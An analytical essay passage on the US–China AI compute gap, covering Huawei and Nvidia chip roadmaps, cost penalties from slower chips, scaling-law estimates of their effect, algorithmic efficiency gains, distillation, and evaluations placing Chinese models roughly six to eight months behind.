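Huawei's plans are less certain than Nvidia's because Huawei has to double its performance without much better manufacturing. The 950 and 960 use the same SMIC process, which fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for TSMC's Rubin process. Epoch AI expects SMIC to stay at about half of TSMC's density through 2030, so most of Huawei's improvement will have to come from putting more silicon into each package.

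Huawei also hopes to stack layers of processor silicon, but the first Ascend built that way isn't due until 2030. Nvidia plans to stack denser silicon in its Feynman generation in 2028. Epoch AI therefore expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. A constant lag doesn't imply that the performance gap will keep widening. The Ascend 970's announced 8-bit speed is between a fifth and a quarter of Rubin's, so the future gap depends largely on how much Feynman improves on Rubin and how soon it ships.

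### When slower chips become more expensive computation

Training on a chip one-seventh as fast costs less than seven times as much, because the chip itself is cheaper. Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for an Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for a B300. The B300 is 6.75 times as fast at 4 bits, but only 3.4 times as fast per dollar at those prices. At 8 bits it is 2.3 times as fast per dollar, and the two chips offer equal memory bandwidth per dollar. If a B300 costs $53,000, the price IFP uses, its 8-bit advantage per dollar falls to 1.7 times.

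Networking can turn a gap between chips into a gap in cost even when the price of the chips falls in proportion to their speed. If servers and energy, which make up 81% of the cost of IFP's B300 cluster, cost the same for each unit of computation but every chip needs its own network connection, then

cost penalty = 0.81 + 0.19 × speed gap between chips

The penalty rises from 1.8 at a gap of 5 to 2.3 at a gap of 8 and 4.0 at a gap of 17. The roadmaps therefore matter even to a buyer who pays a fair price per FLOP/s, unless cheaper connections are good enough for slower chips.

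Power adds to the cost in a similar way. IFP's efficiency estimate implies that a data centre full of Huawei 910Cs does 40% as much work as a Blackwell one with the same power supply. Nvidia claims that Rubin does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as Blackwell. If that held for training and Huawei's efficiency did not improve, the Huawei data centre would do about 7% as much work as a Rubin one. China can build more data centres, but each one needs land, cooling and a grid connection as well as power.

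Factory output is the most serious problem, because a slow chip can use as much scarce material as a fast one. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia gets 2.7 times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte of memory in 2026. It expects this to rise to nine times by 2028, though that may be too high given Huawei's new timetable. When memory is the limit, weaker chips mean less total computing power, however much buyers are willing to pay.

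Making each chip larger can be expensive too. A larger chip is more likely to contain a defect, and the share of chips that work falls exponentially with area. In Epoch AI's example, a process that produces working phone chips 70% of the time at 137 square millimetres would produce working chips about 35% of the time at 400 square millimetres and about 12% at 800. Doubling the area from 400 to 800 square millimetres would therefore take nearly six times as much silicon per working chip, for at most twice the performance.

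This probably explains why Huawei made the 950's two processor dies about 400 square millimetres each, down from about 665 in the 910C. Huawei could put more small dies in each package, but then one packaging failure would waste more working dies.

### What half the computing power does to a model

A developer that accepts a penalty of 2 without raising its budget has to train with half the computation. An older result gives a rough idea of how much worse the model would be. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and fitted a formula to their errors, now known as the Chinchilla scaling law:

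error = 1.69 + 406 ÷ parameters^0.34 + 411 ÷ training tokens^0.28

The error is low when a model assigns a high probability to the token that comes next. No amount of training would remove the constant 1.69, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the reducible error, which falls as the model gets larger and trains on more text. If the developer splits its compute optimally between model size and training text, the reducible error is proportional to training compute raised to the power of about −0.154.

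Halving the training compute therefore raises the reducible error by a factor of 2^0.154, or about 11%. A penalty of 5 raises this error by 28%, and a penalty of 10 by about 42%. For Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a total error of 1.94, of which 0.25 is reducible. Halving the training compute would raise Chinchilla's total error by about 1.4%.

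That average difference is small, but it may be concentrated in the few tokens that decide whether a proof or a program works. Most tokens are easy to predict, such as the end of a common word, and models of very different ability get them right. A long task also has many steps at which a mistake can ruin the result. If a model makes a fatal mistake in 1% of steps, it finishes a hundred-step task 37% of the time. Raising the mistake rate by 11%, to 1.11%, lowers that to 33%, and raising it by 28%, to 1.28%, lowers it to 28%. This assumes that mistakes rise in proportion to the reducible error, which nobody has shown to hold in general.

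Much of the leading laboratories' progress also comes from changes of this size. Under the same formula, a fivefold increase in training compute, about a year's growth, lowers the reducible error by only 22%. In Amodei's illustration of scaling, spending ten times as much raises the share of coding tasks solved by 20 percentage points. At that rate, halving the computation lowers the share by about 6 points, and cutting it to a fifth lowers the share by 14.

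DeepMind's researchers fitted the formula to models of up to about 16 billion parameters, and Grok 4's training run used more than 800 times Chinchilla's training compute. Developers now often train a small model on far more text than the formula recommends, because a small model is cheaper to run, and they use reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The formula doesn't account for the savings from running a smaller model or the gains from reinforcement learning.

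It also assumes that both developers have equally good methods and data, although a restricted developer can afford fewer experiments for the same money.

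## How far better algorithms make up for less computing power

A developer with half its rival's computing power could train an equally good model if its methods were twice as efficient. But the rival can usually adopt the same methods, so the penalty for slower chips can persist even when training methods improve quickly.

### How fast training methods improve

Algorithmic efficiency improves when reaching a given level of capability takes less training compute. If one model takes 10²⁵ FLOP to reach a certain test score and a later one takes half as much, efficiency has doubled. Savings from better model designs, training procedures and data all count as efficiency gains.

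Researchers mostly estimate how fast algorithms improve from records of past models. They can pick a score and measure how fast the least compute needed to reach it fell, or they can fit a formula relating capability, compute and release date to many models at once. Ho and colleagues (2024) fitted such a formula to language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a gain of nearly threefold a year. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, report a halving time of nine months for image recognition.

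*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that Amodei's guess of fourfold a year and a price-based estimate of about threefold are close to the older figure. Several studies of recent models give higher rates. The table includes estimates from Ho and colleagues and from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, as collected in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. It also includes Epoch AI's own guess and the range in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Pre-training is the main training run on text, before developers tune the model's answers.

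| Estimate | What it covers | Efficiency gain per year | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI, 2025 | Models from 2023 to 2025, with post-training | 16- to 60-fold | |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | All training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

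The ranges are wide because companies rarely publish their training compute and most tests become too easy within a few years. A few unusual models can also distort the result. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4. GPT-5 performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute, probably because Grok 4 was inefficient. Treating that difference as one month of algorithmic progress would imply an efficiency gain of 5¹², or more than 200 million-fold, a year.

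Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score. GPT-4, trained with about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, scored 126 in March 2023. Two years later, an updated DeepSeek-V3 scored 137 with a sixth of the compute. Training efficiency therefore improved at least 2.5-fold a year, and probably more, because DeepSeek's model also scored higher.

Much of the improvement may come from better data rather than better algorithms. Developers now filter their training text heavily and add material written by other models. Gundlach estimates in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that algorithms improve only about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay the same.

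### Why a shared method leaves the penalty in place

If the chips stay the same, better methods cancel a cost penalty after

months = 12 × log(cost penalty) ÷ log(efficiency gain per year)

If the compute needed halves every eight months, better algorithms offset a penalty of 2 in eight months. At a tenfold gain a year, they do so in less than four. Even the H20's penalty of 6.4 would be offset in 21 months at the older, eight-month rate. On this calculation, a Chinese developer facing a $20 million bill for a $10 million model could wait less than a year and train an equally good one for $10 million.

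But by then, an American developer using the same methods could train that model for $5 million or, as Amodei would expect, spend $10 million on a stronger one. Both developers' costs have halved, so the penalty is still a factor of 2.

However, shared methods shorten the delay in months. The earlier delay formula compared only training compute, but a developer with half the leader's compute and this year's methods will train a better model than the leader did when it last used that much compute. If leading training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute (their product) grows 15-fold, and a penalty of 2 puts the restricted developer about three months behind instead of five. For the H20, the delay falls from 14 months to eight. But if new methods reach the restricted developer six months late, a penalty of 2 means a delay of five to six months.

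Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of rising efficiency, which they define to include cheaper chips as well as better algorithms. The access effect is the falling cost of reaching a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is the rise in what a fixed budget can achieve. If everyone's efficiency improves equally, capabilities spread to developers with smaller and smaller budgets, but the biggest spenders still reach each new capability first.

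The access effect implies that export limits can only delay China from reaching a particular capability, and the performance effect implies that American developers will have something better by then. The value of that lead depends on the use. Classifiers have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra computing power helps little there. In direct contests such as financial trading, a slightly better model can win most of the reward.

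Pilz and colleagues hold each developer's spending constant in their basic model, but they note that the largest developers have raised their spending fastest, which widens the gap.

By contrast, the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) predicts that models trained on modest budgets will approach the best ones as returns to computing power diminish. The Chinchilla scaling law gives this some support. Under that law, a developer with half as much compute as another always has about 11% more reducible error, but this error shrinks as compute grows. If both developers used a hundred times as much compute, their reducible error would fall by about half, and so would the difference between them. However, even a small difference in error can matter on long tasks.

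### Whether better methods need more computing power

The calculations so far assume that a method saves the same share of compute for everyone. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models with and without well-known improvements. Most individual changes gave less than a twofold gain in compute efficiency. Together, the improvements gave a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

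The main exception was the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models. Gundlach and colleagues found that its advantage over the LSTM, a common design before 2017, was about sixfold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, they estimate that all the improvements they considered gave a combined 3,360-fold gain since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the transformer and the Chinchilla law's better balance between model size and training text. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold.

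If so, developers with tiny budgets missed most of the measured progress. Chinese laboratories' budgets are much closer to the leaders'. If a new method scaled as the transformer did in these experiments, a developer with half the leader's compute would gain about a quarter less from it than the leader. A developer with a tenth of the compute would gain about 60% less.

However, the study extrapolates a long way. Its largest models had 29 million parameters, and the comparison with LSTMs stopped short of 10¹⁷ FLOP, about five orders of magnitude below the budgets of 2023. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning and other methods developed since then. If the result holds, part of the measured efficiency gain comes from growing compute, and the 15-fold figure above counts some progress twice.

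*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) also separates methods that help mainly at large scale from those that help at any scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the transformer's gain at 10- to 50-fold at large scale. Multi-query attention, which makes a finished model more efficient to run, gave no gain in training.

Finding such methods may also take large experiments. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, described many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Others work only in larger models. Training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time, so a laboratory limited to small tests might have dropped the idea. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing power could slow the discovery of better methods as well as their use.

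Chinese developers have still made valuable improvements to their algorithms. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, a year after K2, with two changes to how information passes through the model. The company says these changes improved its scaling efficiency by about 2.5 times, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight AI model*. That is slightly below the older estimate of a threefold improvement each year for the whole field. By Moonshot's own figure, the changes would help it keep pace with its rivals but would not make up for having less computing power.

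### What followers gain

A method narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) applies this test to laboratories with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

Epoch AI doubts that poorer laboratories can invent methods faster than richer ones. Poorer laboratories have more reason to take risks, because a failed run costs them less than it would a company training much larger models. But OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs.

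Copying an algorithmic advance is easier than inventing one, because the follower already knows that the idea works. Within seven months of the release of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came fairly close to matching it. The team had only a rough description of the design and used about half the compute. DeepSeek's R1 appeared about four months after OpenAI previewed o1, the first reasoning model. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and speculatively guesses that o1 took ten times as much.

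The follower still has to train its own model, which takes about three months even if it knows exactly what to do. Leaders now publish less than they did. OpenAI described the design, data and methods behind GPT-2 in 2019 but gave almost no such details for GPT-4 in 2023. Leaders can also copy followers, especially when Chinese laboratories publish their methods.

Open weights, meaning model parameters that anyone can download, save the follower even more work because it can adapt a finished model for a small fraction of the original training cost. But the strongest open models are now Chinese, so Chinese developers can build on one another's work this way, though not on the best American models.

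Poorer laboratories can learn from stronger models through distillation, which means training a model on another model's output. Epoch AI considers this the most promising way for them to catch up. DeepSeek trained Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models on about 4 billion tokens of output from its R1 model. A version with 32 billion parameters scored 94% on a mathematics test, compared with R1's 97%. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 84% on the same test, but only 34% on a test of difficult science questions where R1 scored 72%. MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens from Claude, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used.

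The savings from distillation are hard to measure across a broad range of abilities. Olmo 3, an open American model, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens, but distillation was only part of its training. Epoch AI guesses that distillation could reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. Distilled models tend to do worse on questions that require a lot of knowledge, and they may do better on tests than in real use. The follower still needs to do its own reinforcement learning.

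American companies can make distillation harder by withholding their best models or hiding the models' reasoning. Anthropic described stronger defences in October 2026, and DeepSeek is reportedly having trouble with such restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Since 2023, the leading model on Epoch AI's index has always been American. Through 2025, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, though the gap ranged from four to 14 months. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scored 144.6, the same as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro eight months earlier. According to Epoch AI, the leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a seven-month lag amounts to about eight points. The leading score reached 166 in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, according to Epoch AI's *AI software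 progress*.

The US government has found a similar lag. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) called Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model in November 2025 but found that it still trailed the leading American models. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, two of which had non-public questions, across five fields. It estimated each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. CAISI (2026) found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

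V4 Pro looked only about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose. It did almost as well as GPT-5.5 on well-known mathematics tests, but it scored 44% on CAISI's private programming test, where GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Private tests are better evidence because developers can prepare a model for public ones.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 then seemed to close the gap. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, ranked it behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Analysts had not expected a Chinese model this strong until early 2027, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute said that China had caught up and that the usual lag of six to eight months no longer held, as reported in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot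 AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

Other tests were less favourable. According to thezvi's *On Kimi K3*, K3's preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch AI's index was exactly on the existing Chinese trend. British and American government testers also assessed its hacking ability (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). On 41 tasks that required exploiting flaws in Google's Chrome browser, K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the best American models did so on 20 tasks on average. K3 completed an attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest models. The government tests cover only hacking, and Moonshot may be weaker there than in other fields.

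The British institute had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the leaders, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. This suggests some catching up, although the estimate covers open models in general, not only Chinese ones.

Results for K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version that Moonshot released in October, depend heavily on the test. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that the model initially beat GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's index. Artificial Analysis then rebuilt the index so that laboratories could not train on most of its questions, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. Tom's Hardware reports that K3.1 Pro scores 47 on the current index and the newer Claude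 Fable 5.2 scores 65.

EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) puts K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, a smaller gap than other sources report, perhaps because it compares different models. It also reports that K3.1 Pro matched an American model on a separate index within 93 days, a shorter lag than most other estimates. Epoch AI put Zhipu's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware. The broad evaluations still support a lag of roughly six to eight months in late 2026.

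### What explains the lag

Chinese developers stayed this close to their rivals while using less computation. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, took 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, barely more than DeepSeek's R1, released that January. Yet it scored 145, compared with R1's 139. OpenAI used about 16 times as much computation for GPT-5. Most of the Chinese progress that year therefore came from better methods and data, possibly including data from American models.

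The short lag doesn't show that spending offset slow chips either, because many Chinese developers had stockpiled, rented or smuggled Nvidia chips. The White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips and training on the outputs of Anthropic's model, according to Inc. Russia. If Moonshot trained K3 on such chips, its success is little evidence of what the same run would have cost on an H20 or an Ascend. A developer renting B300s in Malaysia could have trained at close to the American price.

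It is just as hard to show that the export controls caused the lag. Chinese investment in data centres is about a sixth of American investment. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year and everyone has the same methods, a developer with a sixth of the leader's budget would be eight months behind even with identical chips. If efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold, that developer would be five and a half months behind. The difference in spending alone could account for nearly all the lag. But if McGuire is right that the chip shortage keeps Chinese spending low, the controls are partly responsible for that difference too.

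Companies outside China can fall behind without any export limits. Mistral AI, a French company, has access to Nvidia's best chips, but its Mistral Medium 3 scored 135 on Epoch AI's index in May 2025, four points less than DeepSeek's R1 had scored in January. The seven-month average also starts in 2023, after the first controls took effect, so there is no earlier period to compare it with.

The lag also hasn't closely followed the cost penalty. On chip prices alone, the penalty for the best legal Nvidia chip rose from 2.9 in early 2024 to 7.3 in late 2025, but Chinese models were still only about eight months behind in December 2025. This is only weak evidence that the limits had little effect, because developers were still training on older chips and could rent better ones abroad.

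Those alternatives are now shrinking. Zhipu has reportedly delayed new models because it has less access to advanced chips, and Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the gap could grow to nine months if distillation also becomes harder. Washington restricted remote access only weeks after Anthropic announced its stronger defences, so if the gap widens in 2027, it will be hard to separate the effect of losing chips from the effect of losing access to American models' outputs.
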